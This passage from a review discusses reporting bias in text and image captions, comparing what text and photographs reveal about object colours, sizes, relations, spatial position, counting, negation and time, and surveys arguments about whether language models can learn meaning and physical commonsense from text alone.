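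score(o) = p(o) × p(o₁ | o) × p(o₂ | o) × …

For example, if the other objects are a sink, a towel and a mirror, "toothbrush" should score well and "tractor" badly. The probabilities came either from about 4,500 labelled photographs or from text. The test covered more than 78,000 objects of over 700 types, in photographs that the program had not used for counting.

Two of the text-based methods, the topic model and one that used grammatical links between words, ranked the hidden object higher on average than the counts from photographs did. When rare types of object counted as much as common ones, every method based on running text did better than the counts from photographs.

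The text-based methods probably won because there were too few photographs. Seven hundred types of object can form about 245,000 pairs, and 4,500 photographs contain too few examples of most of them. A larger set might well have reversed the result. But the text-based methods could not have won if writers' habits had badly distorted which objects appear together in text. People may rarely write that toothbrushes are kept near sinks, but they mention both when they describe someone getting ready for bed.

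Counts from photographs did better than text-based methods in a second test, in which the program had to guess what a person in a picture was doing. Given the correct object and type of scene, the photograph counts ranked the right action 0.28 places below the top on average, compared with 10.2 places for the best text-based method. The photograph counts had an advantage because many of the pictures used for counting and testing were alike, such as those of people riding motorbikes over mountains as a sport. The labels also helped because they used specific verbs, such as "drive a car", where ordinary text might have "use the car". It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gap came from information missing from the text.

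### Colours in Visual Genome and Wikipedia

Images have a much clearer advantage for colour. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, counted the colours that people had assigned to objects in Visual Genome. They merged similar shades, so that "crimson" counted as red, and ignored object-colour pairs that were too rare. They also collected pairs from Wikipedia sentences that fitted set patterns, then compared both sources with CoDa's ratings.

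| | Visual Genome | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation × 100, all objects | 64.3 | 33.4 |
| One typical colour | 62.2 | 29.6 |
| Two to four colours | 69.3 | 33.9 |
| Any colour | 58.4 | 38.2 |
| Top colour matches, one typical colour (%) | 80.2 | 35.5 |

The comparison covers 355 objects for Visual Genome and 302 for Wikipedia, so chance can't explain the 31-point gap in the overall correlation. The gap also doesn't seem to be mainly due to the amount of data. Objects with one typical colour had an average of 495 colour labels in Visual Genome and 352 colour mentions in Wikipedia, but their top colour was correct more than twice as often in Visual Genome.

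However, Wikipedia is a fairly weak representative of text. In Paik and colleagues' counts, the most frequent colour in Google Books was correct for 43.9% of single-colour objects. Visual Genome's 80.2% is still far higher, although the two figures cover different sets of objects.

Some of the errors have causes other than people leaving out the obvious. Wikipedia's top colour for penguins is blue, because it has an article on a species called the blue penguin. CoDa has black first, followed by white and grey. Visual Genome differs from CoDa on "mouse" because most of the mice in its photographs are computer mice, which are usually black. People who see only the word tend to think of the animal and choose white or grey. The photographs may accurately reflect what "mouse" refers to in homes and offices, while CoDa may reflect what people think of first.

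The comparison shows that text written to describe pictures is a better source of colours than an encyclopedia, at least for this method of counting. Visual Genome's labellers, unlike people writing for Wikipedia, were describing what was in front of them, so an ordinary colour was worth recording, though they left things out as well. The labels are themselves text, and a text-only model could train on them without seeing a photograph, so the comparison doesn't show that a model needs images to learn colours.

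### Sizes from text, images and both

Unlike colour, size can't be read directly from either images or text. An apple close to the camera can look larger than a car, and hardly anyone writes that a car is bigger than an orange. Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2016) combined size estimates from both sources in *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?*

For text, they ran web searches with patterns such as "[object] is * [unit] tall" and collected the numbers. For images, they took photographs from the website Flickr with tags for two objects, and used software to draw a box around each object and estimate its distance from the camera. They then calculated

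size₁ / size₂ = (area₁ / area₂) × (depth₁² / depth₂²)

where area is the area of the box and depth is the distance. If a cat and a car fill boxes of the same area but the car is four times as far away, the method makes the car 16 times as large.

Some pairs of objects, such as sofas and trees, rarely appear in the same photograph. The method links them through other objects, for example by comparing sofas with cats and cats with trees. It treats each object's size as a range, not a single number, and looks for the set of ranges that best fits all the measurements. The combined version fits the ranges to both the numbers from text and the ratios from photographs.

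To test the method, Bagherinezhad and colleagues asked people which of two objects was bigger, and dropped pairs for which the answer was not obvious. They then inferred further pairs from these answers. For example, if a house is bigger than a car and a car is bigger than a cat, a house is bigger than a cat. This produced 486 pairs from 41 objects. The method was right for 75.3% of them using text alone, 78.4% using images alone, and 83.5% using both. Guessing would have scored 50%.

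The 3-point gap between text and images amounts to about 15 pairs. Each object appears in about 24 pairs on average, so a bad estimate for one object could account for the gap. The gain from combining the sources, about 25 pairs, is also fragile, but it is more believable because the combined method did better on most objects than simpler methods that used only text or only images. Text was more helpful for giraffes, motorbikes and houses, and images were more helpful for watermelons, apples and donkeys.

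The text result shows that a program can infer a fact from text even if no one has stated it. Few writers compare the sizes of cars and oranges, but many give the length of a car, and some give the width of an orange. A program that has both numbers can make the comparison itself. However, Bagherinezhad and colleagues note that earlier programs underestimated the size of cars because web searches found the sizes of so many toy cars.

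### Plausible actions and clip art

Relations between objects are harder to extract from photographs than colours or sizes. Vedantam, Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Learning Common Sense Through Visual Abstraction* (2015) by asking people to make pictures from clip art, in which every object already has a label. Twenty people illustrated each of 213 relations, such as "hold onto" or "sleep next to", producing 4,260 scenes.

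The aim was to judge whether a new claim is plausible by its similarity to familiar ones. People often write that squirrels want nuts but seldom that squirrels look at nuts. In text-based vectors, "look at" is closer to "feel" than to "want". In a picture, however, a squirrel that wants a nut is usually looking at it, so a program trained on pictures can learn that the two are related.

The test had 14,332 claims. About a third came from photo captions, and the rest were random combinations of nouns and relations. Ten people judged whether each claim was typical, and the programs ranked the claims by plausibility. The scores below are average precision, which is 100 if a program ranks every plausible claim above every implausible one. A random ranking would score about 37.

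| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Frequency on the web | 44.6 |
| Word vectors from Wikipedia | 68.4 |
| Clip art | 68.7 |
| Word vectors from captions | 72.2 |
| Word vectors from captions, with clip art | 73.6 |

Judging claims by how often they appear on the web was barely better than chance, which fits Gordon and Van Durme's warning against treating common claims as true. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia did almost as well as the clip art. A program that uses similarities between words extracts far more information from text than one that searches for exact statements.

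The pictures added 1.4 points to the best text-based method. Switching from Wikipedia to captions had added 3.8 points, so the kind of text mattered more than the presence of pictures. This comparison favors captions, however, because many of the claims came from captions. The pictures also had an advantage, because people drew them specifically to illustrate relations. They show what people imagine when they read "hold onto" rather than how often people hold things.

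### ConceptNet and the missing 83%

Volunteers supplied ConceptNet's first facts through a website called Open Mind Common Sense. Someone who would never mention in conversation that people sit on chairs can reasonably write it when asked on a form what chairs are for. Programs then turned the volunteers' sentences into triples, and later versions of ConceptNet added material from other sources.

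ConceptNet is useful but uneven. Le and colleagues list entries saying that bottles are found in stores and that a chair is located near "your bottom". In their object-guessing test, ConceptNet did worse than every text-based method, and its estimates were the furthest from the photographs. Le and colleagues attribute this to gaps in its coverage. It may also have done poorly because knowledge graphs are not designed to record frequency. For example, a triple that places bottles in stores does not show whether a bottle is more likely to be in a store or a kitchen.

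Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Visually Grounded Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition*, report that 83% of the triples in datasets of visual relations are missing from ConceptNet. They based this figure on a random sample of 200 triples from Visual Genome, which they checked by hand, accepting variations in wording. Given the sample size, the true figure for Visual Genome is probably between 77% and 88%, and other datasets could differ.

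Vedantam and colleagues found an even larger gap for types of relation. Only one of their 213, "made of", was in ConceptNet.

Both findings show that images could add a great deal to ConceptNet. They don't show that text lacks the same facts, though they are sometimes taken as evidence that it does. ConceptNet is a tiny sample of what people have written. A novel may have dozens of sentences in which someone holds a bottle, even if no volunteer ever entered "a person can hold a bottle" on a website. No list could be complete in any case, since Vedantam and colleagues point out that their 213 relations and 2,466 nouns could form about a billion claims. Also, a triple from a photograph may describe a single event, such as a cat sitting on a piano, which doesn't belong in a collection of general facts.

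Finding out whether text lacks these facts would require searching a large body of text for them, including sentences that only imply them. Yao and colleagues did not do this, but another of their experiments is relevant. They tested several methods on 3,496 triples from Visual Genome that the methods had not seen. A program that extracted triples from three million captions did poorly, and so did BERT, the text-only model, when it had to fill in the missing relation without further training. BERT did much better after training on other Visual Genome triples. The best method, which used images, beat the text-only models by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, or by 6.4 points when rare relations counted as much as common ones.

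BERT may have learned part of this from the extra triples, for example that people tend to hold small objects. But to apply that pattern to a new object, it would also need information about the object's size, and it had been trained without images.

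## What photographs and their captions leave out

A collection of captioned photographs can leave out facts about the world for three reasons. People photograph some things more than others, a still image shows only some of what is true of the objects in it, and a caption mentions only part of what the image shows.

### What people photograph

Researchers who study image datasets distinguish selection bias, a preference for certain kinds of picture, from capture bias, which comes from how people take pictures. *Salient Object Detection* (2014), a survey of programs that find the most noticeable thing in an image, lists putting the subject in the middle as the most common capture bias. The habit is so strong that a program that always chose the centre often scored higher than programs designed to predict where people look.

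*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that people pose when they know someone is photographing them, and that dataset builders tend to use convenient sources such as search engines. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) lists features of large image datasets, including picturesque landscapes, vivid colours and people as the main subject. *SNAP* (2025) examined the camera settings stored in image files and found significant biases in all the datasets it covered, although only 1–6% of images from general web crawls still had this information.

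These biases probably affect how often things appear in photographs more than how they look. A banana in a still life is as yellow as one in a lunchbox. But people take far more photographs at weddings than while washing up, so counting photographs is a poor way to learn how common an activity is.

### What a still image cannot show

A photograph of an iron doesn't show whether it is hot, and a photograph of a closed suitcase doesn't show what is inside. A ball photographed in mid-air may be rising or falling. Viewers guess such facts from what they know about similar objects. Text can have an advantage because people write "careful, it's hot" when the heat isn't visible.

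Weight is the best-studied example. According to the survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), models estimate it from an object's apparent size, its category and learned links between appearance and weight. The estimates are usually more reliable for a restricted range of objects than for objects in general. *PhysQuantAgent* (Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current vision-language models can't estimate mass reliably, though visual prompts improve their accuracy.

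Missing information is only part of the problem. In *PhysCaP* (2026), a vision-language model estimated the weights of five objects from images, with an average error of about 151 grams. The researchers then gave the model the forces on a robot's joints as the robot lifted each object, the object's name, or both. The average error was 193 grams with the forces, 217 with the name and 135 with both, and none of these was a significant improvement. The force readings contained evidence of weight that the images lacked, but the model could not convert them into grams.

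Other sensors can provide information about different properties. *Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference* (2025) describes one model that used graphs of force to estimate how thick a liquid was, and another that used images from a touch sensor to predict hardness and roughness.

### What people mention when they label a picture

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, measured what captions omit. They used COCO, which has five captions for each photograph and separate labels for the objects in it, and compared the captions with the labels for 73 types of object. The type omitted most often was mentioned in only about half of the photographs that contained it. For many types, most of the omitted objects were small or medium-sized in the picture.

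Captions omit properties too. In one example, the caption describes a motor scooter as yellow, but the caption for a photograph of yellow bananas doesn't mention their colour. A program trained on these captions in the usual way treats the bananas as an example of something that isn't yellow.

To avoid this, Misra and colleagues separated two questions: whether something is in the image, and whether a person would mention it. For each word, their program calculates

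p(mentioned) = p(mentioned | present) × p(present) + p(mentioned | absent) × p(absent)

where every probability also depends on the image. Suppose the program is 95% sure that a picture of bananas contains yellow, but has learned that people mention yellow in only 10% of such cases. The first term is then about 0.1, so a caption without "yellow" no longer counts as strong evidence against yellow being there.

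The program learned from captions alone, without the object labels. When Misra and colleagues tested how well it recognised the 73 types of object, its average precision was 66.8, compared with 63.7 for the standard method of learning from captions and 76.3 for a program trained on the full labels. It therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the other two. It also learned some of people's habits, such as mentioning that a sheep is pink but leaving out the colour of a pumpkin.

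If a caption leaves out "yellow", a model can still learn the word from other pictures, but relations such as "left" and "before" have no consistent appearance.

### Why captions omit positions, numbers, absences and time

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues use pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people say, to predict four kinds of omission. They rely mainly on Grice's maxims, including the maxim of quantity.

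- Position: someone captioning a photograph of two pets will probably write "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" suggests that the arrangement matters, and leaves it unclear whose left the writer means. People do mention position when one object is a natural landmark for the other, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster".
- Number: "six cats" takes more effort to write than "a group of cats", because the writer has to count, and readers seldom care about the exact figure.
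- Absence: nobody looking at a cat and a dog has a reason to write that there are no parrots. People also find negative sentences slower to process.
- Time: if a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to say that the ball will come down. In less obvious cases, the writer may not know what happened next.

A caption's purpose can change what is worth including. If a photograph of a cat and a dog is meant to introduce the newly adopted cat, the caption can focus on the cat and mention the dog only in relation to it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, apply this idea to absent objects. They call the absence of a basketball true but trivial, so they built a set of about 12,000 captions about things whose absence matters for safety, such as the guard on an angle grinder.

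Kamath and colleagues tested their predictions on the public training data of three vision-language models. OpenCLIP learned from LAION, a collection of about two billion images and the descriptions attached to them on websites. LLaVA-1.5 learned partly from text that GPT-4 wrote, and Molmo partly from descriptions that paid workers spoke aloud.

The researchers searched for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of"; the numbers from two to ten; "not" and "n't"; and "before" and "after". Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they checked 100 matches by hand for each skill in each dataset and reduced the totals accordingly. The table gives the estimated percentage of entries that express each kind of information about the image.

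| Dataset | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO captions | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions.

The 0.1% figure for position covers only four phrases. Kamath and colleagues left out "on" because almost all its uses in a small sample were like "on sale", and they did not count "behind" or "next to". Even 0.1% of LAION's two billion captions is about two million examples, but their rarity matters if a model can do well in training without learning from them.

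### Four tests and a gap of 54 points

Kamath and colleagues then tested whether models lacked the skills that captions seldom call for. Each test was adapted from an existing one:

- Position: 412 photographs of two household objects, with a choice of "on", "under", "left of" or "right of".
- Number: 507 images containing between two and ten of something.
- Negation: 800 images with four captions of the form "a photo of a [thing] that is not [property]", of which only one is true.
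- Time: 200 images with a choice between "before" and "after" an event.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The models listed below Molmo were trained on data that their developers have not fully disclosed.

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP, large (ViT-H/14) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
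| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
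| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Kamath and colleagues report that open models fall 54 points behind people on average. That figure matches the average for the ten models trained on the public datasets. Six of those models are versions of OpenCLIP, which are about 64 points behind. The other four are LLaVA and Molmo models, which are about 40 points behind, and the best Molmo model is about 27 behind. The average gap therefore depends heavily on how many OpenCLIP models are included.

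OpenCLIP's scores on negation are far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it ignores the word "not". For a red, round and shiny ball, the right answer is "not square", but a model that ignores "not" will choose "not red", "not round" or "not shiny".

The models' scores only loosely match the caption counts. Molmo's training data has a smaller share of text about position and time than LLaVA-1.5's, yet Molmo does better on both. Molmo's data also includes coordinates that mark where objects are in an image, which a word search would miss.

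### Whether more data or larger models would help

Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion image-caption pairs. Larger models trained on more data made far fewer errors in recognising objects. They did not improve at position or time, and they barely improved at negation, where the error rate stayed near 87%. They did get better at counting, but the researchers estimated from the trend that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. *Visual Reasoning Requires Rethinking Vision-Language Beyond Scaling*, an earlier comparison of nearly 60 models, also found that scale did little to improve reasoning.

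Kamath and colleagues also tested a model trained with captions translated from other languages. It did worse than the English version at everything except negation, and they conclude from this that speakers of all languages omit the same information. One model is weak evidence for that, especially as they did not search the translated captions. The model fell furthest behind in counting, where the English version may have had an advantage because the test images came from LAION.

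The trends come from one family of models, and other families behave differently. In Kamath and colleagues' results, the larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 24 points higher than the smaller one on position. Newer models score almost perfectly on the same kind of test. *Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.5% for GPT-5 and 98.7% for a version of Qwen3-VL with only four billion parameters. Small differences in scores between the two studies mean little, since GPT-4o scored 72.8% in one and 91.5% in the other.

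The test is also easy, because each photograph contains just two objects. On photographs of real rooms, GPT-5 identified the relation between two objects 87% of the time. When Deng and colleagues showed models two views of a scene and asked how the camera had moved, GPT-5 scored highest among the models, at 0.66, compared with 0.91 for people and 0.50 for guessing. Models can also make mistakes about left and right in a single picture. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 scored 0.76 on "left of" and 0.83 on "right of", but 0.93 on "in front of", which a model can more easily guess from the objects' names.

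Models' counting has improved unevenly. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to count between two and ten objects in photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74.4%. With 8 to 80 objects, the best model was right only 52% of the time, although the models used little reasoning and might do better with more. Familiar images can also mislead models. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo et al. (2026) tested counting on images such as an Adidas-like logo and found that accuracy peaked at about 40%, even when models reasoned at length. Removing the background nearly doubled accuracy, which suggests that the models were partly reporting what such images usually contain.

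Trends among small models can be misleading about how larger models will handle negation. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) turned questions about images into negative ones, such as "Who did not write this book?", and tested 20 models. In some model families, performance fell and then rose as models grew. Models that ignore "not" get more negative questions wrong as they get better at the positive versions, until they are capable enough to take "not" into account. The best model answered 72.7% of the negative questions and 92.2% of the originals correctly. People answered 89% of a sample of the negative questions correctly, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

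On the same test, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, found that Qwen3-VL rose from 51.0% with two billion parameters to 70.6% with eight billion, while InternVL3 rose only from 61.2% to 65.1%. Adding an outline of the question's structure and one sentence of advice on answering it raised the larger InternVL3 to 79.1%, so the model must already have had much of the visual information it needed.

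Models still have difficulty ordering events in time when the evidence is purely visual. *Order Matters* (2026) found that models with up to 31 billion parameters could not reliably put images of four events in chronological order. The same models answered correctly when asked in words whether the Wright brothers flew before the Second World War.

These results show that models trained on images and text can acquire the four skills, but they don't show that scale alone is enough. Newer models differ from OpenCLIP in design and training data as well as size. The near-perfect score of a four-billion-parameter model suggests that the data or training method mattered more than size, which supports Kamath and colleagues' case for choosing data deliberately.

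### Missing captions or the wrong kind of training

OpenCLIP's failures may also come from its training task, which is to match each image in a batch to its own caption. The objects' names are usually enough to do this. If a batch has only one picture of a cat and a dog, the model can match it to its caption without encoding which animal is on the left.

*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tested whether suitable captions would solve this by training models of the same type on captions containing "left" and "right", with a left-right reversed version of each example in the same batch. Three training runs scored between 47% and 53% on a choice between two options, no better than chance. Earlier studies with other data found small gains, so the result may not hold in general.

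Attempts to teach negation have also had mixed results. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) trained models on millions of artificial captions containing negation. But *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, after similar training, represented all negative captions nearly the same way, no matter what was negated.

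*Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) left the model unchanged and used a separate program to turn negative captions into positive ones. For "a kitchen with no toaster", the program has the model look for a kitchen and a toaster, then counts the toaster against the image. With this method, a version of CLIP trained on LAION scored 82.4% and 93.0% on two tests of negation. The model could recognise the objects well enough, and its main weakness was handling the word "no".

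### Asking people for what they leave out

If people leave information out of captions because nobody needs it, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues tested this by giving the same 100 COCO photographs to paid workers with four different sets of instructions. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
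|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Molmo | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions asking for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo instructions ask for the number and position of objects, and captions written under them mentioned both more often. Only the new instructions produced many captions about absence or time. When workers had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, they mentioned position and number about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions mentioned absence or time.

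Because the photographs were the same, this is strong evidence that people can supply the information and usually choose not to. The comparison is less clear for time, because COCO's instructions tell workers not to describe what might have happened before or after, so its captions reflect those instructions as well as the workers' habits. Unlike the other captions, captions about time often require the writer to infer the answer. Someone who writes that a ball is about to fall, for example, is adding physical commonsense that the photograph does not contain.

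Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a full training set with the new instructions. Instead, they gave LLaVA-1.5 extra training on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to match the share in the captions they had collected. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary data. That 3.7-point difference is about 19 of the 507 test images. The added counting examples came from an existing set of questions about numbers of objects, so the experiment tested the effect of more counting data but did not test captions written under the new instructions.

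## Arguments about what can be learned from text alone

Co-occurrence counts show what particular texts and photographs contain. Some researchers go further and argue that no amount of text could be enough, while others reply that text conveys much more than it states. The two sides often address different questions, since some arguments are about whether a model can know what words mean and others are about whether it can learn facts such as the colour of bananas.

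### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument against learning meaning from text alone in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They distinguish form, the visible or audible side of language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between forms and what people use them to communicate. People communicate about things outside language, such as a window they want someone to open. A language model trains only on form, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn meaning.

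They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus can pass as B in small talk. Then A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B often said in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail at this task because it requires linking words to real things. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!"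 when they typed in a similar plea.

The failure of one early model, GPT-2, can't show what every text-only model must fail at. The story also combines two abilities, recognising a stick and knowing what a stick can do. The octopus can't recognise a stick, but A can see the sticks herself and needs only advice in words. Like the octopus, B can't see the bear, but he can help because of what he already knows about sticks and animals. The practical question is whether reading could supply enough of that knowledge.

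The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has unusually poor text for learning physical commonsense, since two adults on similar islands have no reason to tell each other that coconuts are hard. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant because the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. But the kind of text matters too, and a language model's training text can include encyclopedias, survival guides and questions from people who don't know the answers. Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say, but this is a problem only for a learner that can't generalise from the replies it has seen.

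Another argument comes from how children learn language. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and studies suggesting that toddlers learn words when they and an adult attend to the same object. This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about a program trained on far more words than any child could hear.

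### Plates, oranges and experience

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) deal more directly with physical knowledge in *Experience Grounds Language*. They describe five levels of access to the world, which they call "world scopes": small collections of text, the text of the internet, perception, physical action and social life. They call perception the main source of reporting bias, because people assume that others see and hear the same things and leave them unwritten.

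One of their test questions is "Is an orange more like a baseball or more like a banana?" They expect a learner with a small collection of text to know little more than that people can hold all three. A learner with internet text might also know that oranges and baseballs roll. Video might show how easily each object deforms, but could mislead a learner about the force involved, because people handle baseballs roughly. A learner that had handled all three would know that an orange feels more like a baseball, but has a peel and is edible like a banana.

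Bisk and colleagues expect that even a learner with endless video would fail to judge whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee, because it has never thrown anything.

These predictions are useful because researchers can test them in words. However, the questions have been in print since 2020, so a recent model could have read discussions of them. The framework is also hard to refute. Under its definitions, a learner that can succeed at its task without perceiving anything hasn't reached the level of perception. If a text-only model answered the frisbee question, a defender could say the question had never required experience.

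Bisk and colleagues also pointed to diminishing returns from larger models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, three models with between 1.5 and 17 billion parameters all scored below 68%. A model with 175 billion parameters gained only eight points. But this slow progress didn't show that a lack of perception caused the remaining errors, and four models were a weak basis for predicting how later ones would perform.

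The most persuasive argument that text is not enough is that people may be unable to put some physical knowledge into words, such as exactly how hard to grip an egg. A learner probably needs another source for that knowledge. But written tests can't measure it well, so a model's lack of it can explain few errors on questions that people answer easily in words.

### A proof about hidden numbers

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any of it run, and then has to run a program itself. They acknowledge that some of the code consists of tests, which specify what a program should produce. For example, "assert x == 3" means that x should equal 3 at that point. Ordinary language has similar statements, such as "this cat is the one Mary owns".

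Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a learner could get from such assertions. Their imaginary learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets the right answer. It must represent each expression so that a second program, which can't ask questions, can tell which expressions are equal.

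They proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string with the same value. "2 + 2" and "4" get the same label, so the second program only has to compare labels.

Learning what expressions mean from text alone can be impossible if their values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages, each with a hidden number M that is either a whole number or infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks about every n up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the answer for 1,001 would be no. Any finite number of yes answers leaves the same uncertainty, so no learner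 can succeed for every language in the family.

The result depends on the learner having to be right in every context without knowing M or any limit on n in advance. If it knew that n never exceeded 1,000, it could reach the answer in about ten questions by repeatedly halving the range. The expressions' values also depend only on the surrounding text, not on the state of the world. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect a similar result to hold.

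The proof also applies beyond text. Someone who ran the programs would have the same problem, because a thousand runs that all print "True" don't show what the next one will print. An engineer who has hung loads of up to 1,000 kilograms from a cable can't be certain from those tests alone that it will hold 1,001. But physical commonsense doesn't require such certainty. A person can know that dropped glasses tend to break and still be wrong about a particular glass.

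### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on a link to objects. "Justice" refers to no object, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. A postage stamp is a physical object, but people would still recognise a stamp made of glass, or one too small to see, if someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

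Piantadosi and Hill defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. The concept of a postage stamp, for example, depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. They argue that text can reveal these relations because human thought produced the text, and they compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity causes. They accept that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as its appearance, but compare it to a person who knows a lot about water without knowing that it is H₂O.

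This argument is a good reply to the claim that text-only models have no access to meaning. It is weaker support for the claim that they get physical facts right, because a model can have the relations between concepts wrong. For example, a model that linked bananas more closely with green than with yellow would still have a concept of bananas, but the concept would be partly wrong.

A different reply is that people can refer to things they have never encountered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the Andromeda galaxy, which people can talk about because they belong to a community that already uses the name. It describes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that language models may be able to refer to things through that community in much the same way. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could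 understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Recent experiments challenge another of Bender and Koller's examples, a hypothetical model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs. Bender and Koller argued that this model would be unable to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping, because its training contained no link between words and pictures.

However, a program may be able to find such links by comparing similarities. In text, "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "truck", and pictures of cats, dogs and trucks may show the same pattern. The program looks for the pairing of words and groups of pictures that makes the two patterns match best. With only these three words, it could identify the trucks but not tell the cats from the dogs, though more words would give it more similarities to compare.

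*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, by Schnaus and colleagues, a system given no paired examples correctly classified 51.1% of images from ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing. In another, by Aho and colleagues, a learner given the matching images for 21 words correctly matched two new words to two new images about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 83 words, it was correct about 90% of the time.

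The vocabulary has only ten categories, but the result is far above chance, so unconnected text and pictures contain some information about which belong together. This weakens the photograph example more than the octopus story, because the octopus had no pictures.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) repeats the objection about meaning. It argues that a system whose symbols are linked only to one another is like a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese, and that adding images to the training data has not solved the problem. If that is right, the objection gives no reason to expect vision-language models to know more than text-only models about the colour of bananas.

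### Sentences that reveal unstated facts

The case for learning facts from text is easier to assess because it rests on particular kinds of sentence. Gordon and Van Durme found from their counts that people rarely state obvious facts, but also listed four constructions that reveal such facts indirectly.

| Construction | Example | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Both my legs hurt" | People normally have two legs |
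| Disconfirmed expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" | Dropped glasses often break |
| Implicit denial | "The tree had no branches" | Trees usually have branches |
| Reference to an individual | "the man I met yesterday" | People sometimes meet men |

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. If someone says that both their legs hurt, the word "both" presupposes that they have two, so a reader can learn the number of legs from a sentence about pain.

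Sentences about disconfirmed expectations are especially useful for learning about events, because in them people's tendency to write about the unusual helps the reader. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the writer mentions the glass because it survived, and "but" shows that this was surprising. Nobody would normally write "I dropped the pillow, but it didn't break".

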